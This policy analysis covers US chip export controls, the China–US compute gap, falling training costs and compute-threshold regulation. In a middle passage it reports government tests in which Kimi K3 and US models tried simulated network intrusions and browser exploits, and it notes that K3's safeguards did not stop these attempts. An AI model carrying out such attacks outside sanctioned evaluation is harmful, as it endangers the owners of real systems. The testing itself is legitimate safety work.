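|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power, 2026 (H100-equivalents) | 880,000 | 23 million |
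| Computing power, 2028 (H100-equivalents) | About 1 million, using only Chinese memory | Nearly 100 million |

The Ascend 950, Huawei's newest chip, does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. At the lowest precision that both companies advertise, Nvidia's current B300 is nearly seven times as powerful as the 950, and Epoch AI expects the gap to reach about 17 times next year. Huawei may match Nvidia on memory speed per dollar, but this helps more with serving a finished model than with training one.

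High-bandwidth memory is the main limit on how many chips Huawei can make. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign-made stacks of it before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out this year. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips rely on stockpiled or smuggled memory. Half use a slower type of memory, and only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China.

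China cannot buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet chipmaking machines, so its leading foundry, SMIC, fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. SMIC also takes around eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend processor, compared with three months for similar work at TSMC, according to a JP Morgan estimate reported by Tom's Hardware.

Huawei's past output makes its domestic suppliers look stronger than they were. The Decoder reported in 2025 that Huawei had got around the controls to stockpile over 2.9 million Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) from TSMC. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to use them up within nine months, but thought SMIC would have enough capacity to replace them by then.

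Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba, compete with Huawei for the same memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets three-quarters of the memory that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, produces for AI chips this year. If the other designers used the remaining quarter as well as Huawei uses its share, their output would equal a third of what Huawei can make from CXMT's memory, too little to change the comparison with Nvidia much.

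The memory shortage should ease. Epoch AI relies on a forecast that CXMT will devote 20 times as many wafers to high-bandwidth memory in late 2028 as at the end of 2025. On optimistic assumptions, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at least 13 times its output this year. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### Shares of the world's compute

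Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China's share is smaller when counted by owner: Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, and their share had fallen over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure excludes smuggled chips, which would raise it to 8 or 9% on Epoch AI's central estimate, and chips rented abroad, which would add a little more.

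Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips their major constraint, according to *AI and the American Dream*, Feith's (2026) June testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. Executives don't usually volunteer weaknesses to investors and customers, so these statements carry some weight. But American policy is also a convenient excuse for a company that is behind, and developers in other countries want more chips too.

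A shortage of electricity is not holding China back. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added, according to *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025).

A lack of money is a more plausible alternative explanation. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, against China's $12.4 billion, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. Companies with so much less to spend would probably have bought fewer chips even without the controls.

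### How far behind the models are

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. On this index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, started an argument about whether the gap between Chinese and American AI had closed. It scored 57 on an index of general ability run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, just behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). It beat both in a front-end coding test, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI" (summarised in the Flanders-China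 Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*).

Others thought K3 was still months behind. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated the gap at four months or more, probably six, partly because K3 seemed better on benchmarks than in practical use. The Decoder reports that Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, considered K3 equal to the best public models of early 2026 in long coding sessions, which also implies a gap of roughly four to six months.

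Part of the disagreement comes from how people measure the gap. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models in jumps, so a Chinese model rarely matches an earlier American one's score exactly. K3 beat every American model released before Fable 5, which came out on 9 June. Counting from that date gives a gap of five weeks, while counting from the release of the best American model K3 beat gives a longer one. Neither method counts models that American developers are already using in-house.

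The gap looks even smaller in percentage scores. Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. But a few points can represent a lot of progress. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That is eight points on its index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

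Chinese developers are much less far behind than the difference in compute alone would suggest. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, and if training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, a developer with a seventh of the compute would be 15 to 17 months behind. The measured gap is around half that or less. Chinese developers may be making up the difference by concentrating their chips on fewer projects, using chips more efficiently or copying from American models. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of such copying, but that analysts did not think it was the only explanation.

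### DeepSeek in early 2025

DeepSeek released V3, a general model, in December 2024. In January 2025 it released R1, which works through problems step by step before answering, only four months after OpenAI had shown its first model of that kind. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3 cost about $5.6 million, a figure that excludes research, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, as investors wondered whether frontier AI needed so many chips. Business Today (2026) reports that R1 briefly matched the best American model that February by Stanford's measure. On Epoch AI's index, however, no Chinese model has ever matched the best American one.

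Critics took the episode as proof that the controls had failed, because a Chinese company had nearly caught up despite them. Chatham House still uses this example. Some went further and argued that scarcity had forced DeepSeek's engineers to find efficiencies that their American rivals had missed.

Supporters thought it showed that the controls were needed, because a company that could do this much with limited chips would do more with unlimited ones. In an essay that January, Dario Amodei argued that V3 was about as good as American models seven to ten months older, and that its low cost was roughly in line with the normal fall in training costs.

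Contrary to both readings, DeepSeek had mostly not been denied good chips when it trained V3. It used about 2,000 H800s, which Chinese companies could buy legally until late 2023. The episode is better evidence of the first rule's loophole than of what happens when a developer cannot get good chips.

DeepSeek's later experience is more informative. It tried to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's chips, but could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, according to Epoch AI. It then went back to Nvidia. In September 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in both performance and cost, and by April 2026 its best model was about eight months behind. Moonshot, by contrast, came closer to the frontier with K3. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips in other countries were decisive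 in developing that model. This contrast is what one would expect if good chips still matter, though two companies are a tiny sample and differ in much besides their chips.

### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have built without the controls, and the simplest comparisons are misleading. Using the gap between the United States and China to measure the controls' effect, for example, ignores the lead the United States already had. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the first chip rule.

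Comparing China before and after the controls is not much better, because too much else changed. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the first rule and set off a huge rise in American spending, which would have widened the compute gap anyway. Chinese firms also stockpiled chips and memory, so each rule took a year or more to have its full effect.

Washington also kept tightening and loosening the rules on chip sales, and until last month Chinese developers could legally rent chips abroad. They have therefore faced only a partial and irregular shortage, and a consistent policy might have had a larger effect.

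The estimated effect of the controls depends heavily on how much computing power Chinese buyers would get without them. As a crude estimate, they might take 17% of Nvidia's computing power this year, the share of its revenue that came from China before the recent restrictions. Or they might take about 4%, China's share of combined US and Chinese private investment in AI. Their actual supply from Huawei and smuggling is about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, if smuggling continues at its 2025 pace.

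| Share of Nvidia's 2026 output that China would buy | H100-equivalents | Delay caused by the controls |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 3.9 million | 8 or 9 months |
| 4% | 1 million | None |

The last column converts the shortfall into time, using the same growth rate for training compute as before. The first row may overstate the controls' effect, because it leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and assumes that less compute translates fully into delay. The second row probably understates the effect, because private investment excludes state money and probably much of what large companies spend from profits. An effect of a few months seems most likely, but these numbers cannot rule out zero.

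The new limits on renting may soon provide better evidence. Cornelißen reports that Z.ai has moved its target for releasing GLM-5.5 from November to the end of the year, and that the restrictions could push it into 2027. If Moonshot lost all its compute abroad, the time between its leading models could grow from six months to a year or more, which would put Kimi K4 in mid-2027. These predictions come from insiders, whose companies would like the rules relaxed. American developers are also making their models harder to copy, so if K4 is late, it will be unclear how much of the delay came from chips.

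### Did the controls work?

Feith, who worked on technology and China at Trump's National Security Council, argues that the controls have worked best where they targeted real chokepoints. His clearest example is extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which the United States and the Netherlands have kept out of China since 2019. The evidence supports him on this. SMIC packs transistors less densely because it lacks these machines, which makes Huawei's chips worse.

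Feith also treats complaints from Beijing and large-scale smuggling as signs that the policy is having an effect. Smugglers' customers would be unlikely to pay up to twice the normal price for chips they could easily replace. But smuggling can also defeat the policy, and Feith warns that vast quantities of American technology may have reached China. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up a third of the country's compute. If so, the smuggling is much stronger evidence that the controls raised the price of chips than that Chinese developers went without them.

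Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, made a broader case for the controls to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025. He argued that China has plenty of energy, talent and manufacturing and meaningfully lags only in compute, so chips are the one thing that could let it close the gap. He said the right question was where the United States would be without the controls, not whether they had been perfect. That is the right question, but his testimony includes no estimate of the answer. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese developers that the controls restrict.

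The best argument that the controls failed is that Washington wanted them to preserve a lead in AI, and by Stanford's measure that lead shrank from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023 to 2.7% in March 2026. Supporters can reply that it would have shrunk faster without controls, and nobody can prove them wrong. But they could explain any result this way, so they need better evidence than they have offered so far. Critics who blame the controls for China's progress have the same problem.

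The argument that the controls backfired is about the longer term. Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper. Epoch AI describes how this could lead to a cycle in which Chinese developers push Huawei's chips to their limits, Huawei uses what they learn to improve its software and next designs, and better chips attract more developers. For now, Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's, and Chinese developers still use Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

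Feith answers that Beijing would have pursued its own chips anyway, because China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls. This is a good reply to the claim that controls created China's ambition, but it is less reassuring about whether China will succeed in chips, because it succeeded in all those industries.

The controls have very probably left China with fewer and worse chips, in large part because of the ban on machines. They have probably also delayed Chinese models by some months. What happened to DeepSeek makes it hard to argue that they had no effect, but they don't seem to have decided the race, given Kimi K3.

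### A slower rival can still train a dangerous model

A delay of some months matters a great deal in a race, but it is much less useful to a regulator trying to stop an unapproved training run. Huawei will make less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia this year. But a tenth of Huawei's output, about 88,000 H100-equivalents, could train a model past California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks if developers used the chips as efficiently as they use Nvidia's. Even at a third of that efficiency, the run would take less than four months.

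Tests of Kimi K3 show what a developer can achieve while behind. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, measured how well K3 could attack computer systems. In one test, models had to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In another, they had to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser.

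| Test | GLM-5.2 (China) | Kimi K3 (China) | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chose, out of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |

K3 was clearly behind the American models, but once someone gave it initial access, it could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network on its own. The simulated network had no active defenders and was built with a way in, so real targets would usually be harder. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. To measure the American models' full ability, the testers switched off their safeguards, which are on in the public versions. An approval regime would aim to catch a model like K3 before release, and four years of chip controls did not prevent Moonshot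 from training it.

The delay still has some value for safety. The UK's AI Security Institute says defenders have a "short window" to prepare before today's best hacking abilities become available without safeguards (reported in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). With a few extra months, software companies can use the leading models to find and fix flaws in their code before attackers have anything similar.

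A lead also gives American developers time to go through review. If the lead is about six months, they could wait the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends once and still be ahead. If they had to wait that long for every generation and Chinese developers did not slow down, two or three waits would use up the lead.

If American developers paused, Chinese developers might slow down too, because part of their progress depends on American models and chips. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China can do with its own compute, talent and data from what it gains through chip smuggling, copying American models and other means. A developer that depends heavily on copying cannot get far ahead of the models it copies. During a pause, it would catch up quickly at first and then slow down, while a developer with its own chips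 and ideas could overtake the American developers.

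## How long will frontier AI need so much compute?

Chip controls can keep a developer from training a dangerous model only while that training takes more chips than the developer can get. Matching the best model in the world takes more compute every year because the leading developers keep using more, but better methods and data steadily reduce the compute needed to match what the best model could do two years ago. Arguments about who leads in AI concern the rising compute needed at the frontier, but safety rules also have to deal with older capabilities taking less compute to reproduce.

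Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier, and the top-scoring model at the end of the period had used almost 5,000 times as much compute as the top-scoring model at the start. Meanwhile, the least compute any major developer needed to reach a fixed score on a broad knowledge test fell 50-fold, or nearly 8,000-fold with smaller developers included. That score was low, at 15% after a correction for guessing, so the compute needed for dangerous skills may not fall as quickly.

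### How fast the cost of a fixed capability falls

Suppose a capability takes C₀ FLOP today and the need falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it takes

C = C₀ ÷ gᵗ

If g is 3, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP to train would take 10^24 FLOP about 2.1 years later (log 10 ÷ log 3). A developer could then reach it with a training run far below the EU's threshold. On the 760 H100s that a Chinese company can rent abroad under the November rule, that run would take 39 days instead of just over a year.

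Researchers estimate g in two main ways. One is to choose a level of capability, find the smallest training run that had reached it by each date, and draw a line through the points. The other is to fit a statistical model to the scores, compute and release dates of many AI models at once. Anson Ho collects the main estimates and adds his own in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The estimates include those in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a 2024 study that Ho led, and a 2025 study by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to be able to halt AI development.

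| Estimate | Method | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical model and fitted lines | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Statistical model | 3× | 2–40× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Statistical model | 6× | 2–50× |
| The same study, as a check | Fitted lines | 10× | 2–400× |
| MIRI | Fitted lines | 16× or 60×, depending on how the lines are averaged | 2–200× around an overall guess of 20× |
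| Epoch AI | Ho's judgement of all the evidence | 10× | 2–50× |

The lowest figure is low partly because the 2024 study covered only pre-training, and only up to 2023. The highest, 60×, is shaky because it is an average that uses subjective weights. MIRI drew a separate line for each level of capability, and the results ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, with a median of 16×. In the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic attributed the high average to two models that had used compute wastefully and so made later ones look efficient. Removing both lowered the average to 44× but left the median at 16×. The critic's other objections are harder to answer, namely that developers increasingly tune models to the tests and that newer models save on training partly by using more compute to answer each question.

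Ho also doubts the statistical models, including his own. His 2024 study assumed that every developer was equally efficient at any given date, and Whitfill has argued that this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. A simple comparison supports a figure at the lower end. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 in 2020 but scores much higher on a general knowledge test, which implies that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls two- to fivefold a year.

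The next table shows why the uncertainty matters. It assumes that a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and that the compute needed to achieve it then falls at a steady rate.

| Yearly fall | Time until the need is a tenth | Time until 760 H100s could train it in 100 days | Time until one H100 could train it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.3 years | 5.3 years | 13 years |
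| 3× | 2.1 years | 3.3 years | 8 years |
| 10× | 1 year | 1.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 50× | 7 months | 11 months | 2.3 years |

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. The last column roughly shows when that might happen, though nobody knows whether such a small training run could ever produce a wide range of dangerous skills. The third column is more relevant to current law. At Ho's central rate, a customer within the November limit could train the model less than two years after it first appeared. To prevent this, BIS would have to cut the limit tenfold every year, to 76 chips and then to 8, and would soon be requiring licenses for ordinary university clusters.

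### Where the savings come from

If training efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would have risen about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds this hard to explain by changes in the models' design, which were fairly modest. He thinks much of the gain came from better data, including text written by other models. Developers with few chips can use better data too, so if he is right, chip controls will hold them back less.

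*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers the more encouraging explanation that some improvements save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. In its experiments, replacing an older design, the LSTM, with a modern Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in runs of 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 26 in runs 30 times larger. The paper estimates that two changes of this kind account for 88% of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a hypothetical example in which an algorithm saves half the compute at 10^15 FLOP and 99.9% at 10^25.

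If most progress works like this, developers limited to small training runs benefit much less than the headline rates suggest. But the paper's experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and it extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times larger. Ho also points out that models improved in the year to February 2026 even though training compute didn't grow much, and better data explains that improvement more easily. Both explanations are probably partly right.

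### Whether the developers with the most compute still get there first

Leading developers can apply the same improvements to far more chips. Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably couldn't catch up through ingenuity. Finding better methods takes many experiments, which use most of the leaders' compute. Copying published ideas is quicker, and a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months. But leaders copy ideas from smaller developers too.

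Efficiency improvements that all developers share shorten the delay caused by a shortage of chips, even though the gap in compute remains. If growth in training compute were the only factor, China's chip shortage would put its developers 15 to 17 months behind, more than twice their average measured lag of seven months. If the compute needed for a given capability also falls threefold a year for everyone, the delay is about nine months, and if it falls tenfold, about six. Shared progress could therefore explain most of the difference between the delay expected from compute alone and the measured lag.

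New dangers will usually appear first in the leading developers' models, which helps an approval regime that covers those developers, because its testers can examine the models. How soon others catch up is uncertain. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that Dario Amodei put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills only ten weeks before Kimi K3 came out. K3 does not refute his estimate, because it came close to the American models on general benchmarks but not in the government hacking tests.

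A lead in compute may also matter less over time. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argued that each increase in compute brings a smaller improvement, so developers with small budgets will eventually come close to the best models. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up whose authors include the same three researchers, found that whether they do depends on the measure of capability. If the measure has a maximum, such as a test score of 100%, the gap always closes eventually. If it has no maximum, the gap usually persists, unless the measure grows extremely slowly with compute (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute).

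Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. Suppose that one model gets 2% of steps wrong and another, trained with 90 times the compute, gets 1% wrong. Their scores, 98% and 99%, differ by only one percentage point, but the second model can complete tasks about twice as long with the same chance of success. It would keep that advantage if both error rates halved again.

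Some dangers probably stop growing much once models are capable enough. If a model can already reliably guide a beginner through a known dangerous procedure, a better model adds little, and chip controls can only delay the day when many developers have a model that can do this. For breaking into well-defended networks, a better model may always help, because the defenders will be using AI too. A lasting advantage in compute could keep the leading developers ahead in that area.

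### Compute used after the main training run

Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's R1, use extra compute each time they work through a question. On some science and mathematics tests, the first such models did as well as ordinary models trained with about ten times the compute, according to Epoch AI. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer or tries many answers.

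This weakens thresholds based on training compute. The EU's threshold covers "cumulative compute" used for training, and Caputo (2025) thinks, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, that lawyers would have to read that phrase quite broadly for it to cover the source of a reasoning model's abilities. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends also counting the compute used to run a model. A regulator would struggle to do this before release, because nobody yet knows how long users will let the model reason.

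Reasoning does not weaken control of chips in general, because long answers need chips too. Someone with few chips can ask only a few hard questions at a time. But the same chips support more use each year. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute did nearly 1.8 times as much work. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated efficiency gains from the prices of open-weight models, where competition keeps profits low, and adjusted for falling hardware prices. It found gains of around threefold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

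Developers also train models after pre-training by having them attempt tasks and rewarding success, a method called reinforcement learning. It uses the same kinds of chips, so it doesn't weaken chip controls or a threshold that counts all training, as the EU's does. A rule that counted only pre-training would miss a growing share of training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to 28% as small models grew from 50 million to 680 million parameters. Frontier models are more than a thousand times larger, so their best share could be quite different.

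Training after the main run also makes total compute a worse guide to which model is more capable. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 by concentrating on later training of a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed the newer, more capable GPT-5.

Developers are also learning to spread training across many sites. This weakens rules aimed at single large clusters, but the training still requires many chips in total.

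### Learning from stronger models, or downloading them

A developer can save compute by training its model on a stronger model's answers (distillation). Epoch AI thinks this cuts the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of skills, but probably not tenfold. The evidence is thin and varies by test. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on the output of its R1 model, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 62% on a set of hard science questions and one with 1.5 billion scored 34%, compared with 72% for R1.

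Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, weakens compute thresholds because they exclude the compute used to train the stronger model. The EU does count the compute used to generate synthetic data, but this adds little. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese developer MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from Anthropic's Claude. Even if Claude used a trillion parameters for every token, generating them would have taken only about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2% of the EU's threshold.

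Distillation also weakens chip controls somewhat, because a developer that uses it needs fewer chips. But a company can slow its imitators in a way chip controls can't, by keeping its best model in-house or limiting who can use it.

Nobody has to repeat the training to use an open-weight model. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to scaling01. If each parameter takes up four bits, about 18 H100s have enough memory to hold the model. The 760 chips that the November rule allows could hold about 40 copies, though fewer in practice because serving users takes extra memory.

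Releasing a model openly therefore defeats controls on training and most controls on chips, though chip controls can still limit how many copies someone runs. An open release can also come much sooner than the savings in the earlier table. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by four months on average, although Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Even if the compute needed for training fell 50-fold a year, a customer within the November limit would have to wait 11 months to train a model that it might be able to download after four. Chip controls therefore also depend on approval, because denying chips to one developer achieves little if another developer with plenty of chips can publish an equally dangerous model without review.

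Barnett prefers to stop dangerous models before they are trained, because countries could not prove to each other that they had deleted every copy of a trained model. Requiring approval at release would still prevent the widest spread.

### Updating or replacing the thresholds

A single compute threshold cannot keep tracking both the frontier and a fixed capability, because training runs grow while better methods reduce the compute that a given capability needs. After two years, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to rise to about 2 × 10^26 to keep tracking the frontier. To keep tracking a fixed capability, it would have to fall to 10^23, if Ho's central estimate is right. More than 200 models had already passed 10^23 FLOP when *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* came out.

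The European debate has mostly been about the growing number of ordinary models above the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to spare their own companies. The European Commission can change the number without a new law, and *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review among its priorities for 2026. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold. A developer above the threshold can already argue that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge explains. This makes raising the threshold less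 urgent, and raising it would let more dangerous models escape review.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* discusses several ways to keep thresholds current. Congress could let an agency change the threshold first and take public comments afterwards, or require a review at fixed intervals. Even if the compute needed for a given capability fell only threefold a year, it would fall to a ninth between reviews held every two years. Regulators could also set the threshold lower than seems necessary, to allow for later improvements to the model. Biden's 2023 executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, since specialised models can be dangerous with far less compute.

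Another proposal is to adjust the threshold for efficiency, as governments adjust for inflation, by defining it as, for example, "10^25 FLOP at 2023 efficiency". But nobody knows how fast efficiency is improving. With Ho's range of 2× to 50× a year, the equivalent threshold after three years would be anywhere between about 10^24 and 10^20 FLOP.

A test based on company spending avoids this problem and covers experiments, reinforcement learning and running models as well as pre-training. Anthropic's testing proposal combines spending or revenue with a compute threshold. But a spending test covers big companies, and a smaller company can also build a dangerous model. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the maker of the GLM models) combined. A limit designed for companies like Anthropic could easily miss both of these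 smaller companies.

Testing what a model can do addresses the danger most directly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes any threshold as a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure, and capability is harder to measure than compute. Tests can miss skills that appear only after further training or with better tools. They also come too late to help regulators decide whether a training run should begin. Ansari would keep compute thresholds as a first filter and follow them with checks on how people use the finished model. That seems the most workable approach to approval, provided regulators can also review a model below the threshold when tests or incidents suggest danger.

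## How approval could be tied to chips and data centres

A regulator with access to chip and data-centre records could check a developer's claims about what it trained, and could enforce a refusal by cutting off the developer's computing power. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, once suggested a simple version: the United States would sell its best chips only to buyers who accepted minimum standards. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) cites his idea and proposes a more precise method that works through the companies that rent out chips.

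### Following one training run

Suppose that a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP on 25,000 rented H100s, which would take just under four months. Its government requires a permit for any run above 10^25 FLOP. No country has a system like this, but it could work as follows:

1. **Sale.** The chipmaker sells the chips to a data-centre operator that has a licence to own them, and enters each chip's serial number, owner and address in a government register.
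2. **Rental.** The operator checks who the developer is, who controls it and what it wants the chips for.
3. **Permit.** The developer sends the regulator its plans for the run and its safeguards, and receives a permit for 10^26 FLOP. Without one, the operator would have to stop the job at 10^25 FLOP, on the twelfth day.
4. **Report.** The developer and the operator separately report how much compute the run used, and the regulator compares the two figures.
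5. **Tests.** Government testers examine the finished model before the developer releases it.
6. **Decision.** If the regulator refuses the model, the operator has to stop running it. Neither this operator nor any other may rent the developer chips for another large run until it has dealt with the problem.

The penalty in the last step would restrict the developer's future projects much more than its use of the refused model. A finished model needs only a few chips to run, so a developer that still had the parameters could use it without the 25,000-chip cluster. Controlling chips is therefore most useful at the permit stage, before the model exists.

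### Chip registers

A chip register would track each advanced chip from manufacture to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Ansari (2026) assesses this and 19 other tools in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Fewer than two dozen factories could make sufficiently advanced processors in 2023, so officials would know where to start counting. The register would also be small, because Nvidia makes only about six million AI chips a year, far fewer than the cars that governments already register.

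A regulator could use the register to see who owns enough chips for a large training run. But the register would not show what the owners were doing with them, or whether the chips were still at the recorded address. When Nvidia first audited Megaspeed, it knew roughly how many chips to look for but could not find about 50,000 of them.

The main drawback is that a complete register would reveal every company's computing capacity, which competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to know. Ansari also cites a warning that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse the register.

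### Customer checks by cloud providers

Banks must check who their clients are before handling their money, a duty known as "know your customer". Egan and Heim would extend it to companies that rent out large amounts of compute. Providers would verify their biggest customers, watch for fraud, keep records and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. A new team in the Commerce Department would run the scheme with the industry's help and regularly review the threshold at which the checks apply.

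The threshold would be a total number of operations, which providers can estimate because they already bill by the chip-hour:

operations = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved

An H100 running at 40% of its peak performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. At that rate, reaching the permit threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, and the whole run takes about 69 million.

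The provider knows the chip-hours but not how efficiently the developer uses them. At 30% of peak, the same run would take 93 million chip-hours. Failed runs and experiments add more, so a difference between the provider's figure and the developer's would justify questions but would not prove that a run went unreported. Even this comparison would be an improvement, because the EU, the UK and the United States have all relied on developers' own compute figures without an independent technical check, according to Ansari.

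Providers could warn the regulator when a customer reached some fraction of the threshold. In the example, a warning at half of 10^25 FLOP would arrive on the sixth day, leaving less than a week to respond. Monthly reports would be too slow. It would be better to apply the checks when a customer reserves a large cluster.

Renting out chips also gives a government more control than selling them, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time but a government cannot recall an exported chip. In 2023, Egan and Heim therefore opposed a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers and preferred to monitor them and restrict the largest users. They feared a ban would lead China to focus on its own computing industry or find other suppliers.

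The provider can often detect AI training without reading its customer's code or data, by using software that monitors power use, network traffic and how hard the chips are working. Ansari cites a test in which such software was right 95% of the time across ten kinds of model. But when training runs are rare, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags. If 100 of 1,000 large jobs were training runs and the software was 95% accurate on both kinds of job, it would correctly flag 95 training runs and wrongly flag 45 other jobs. A regulator could follow up those 140 cases, but shouldn't shut down jobs automatically.

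None of this reveals what a model can do. The checks also miss companies that train in their own data centres, as several of the largest do, unless the law makes those companies keep the same records. Each provider sees only its own share of a customer's computing, so providers would have to exchange information to add up the customer's total use. Egan and Heim want the government to explain how providers could do this without breaking competition law.

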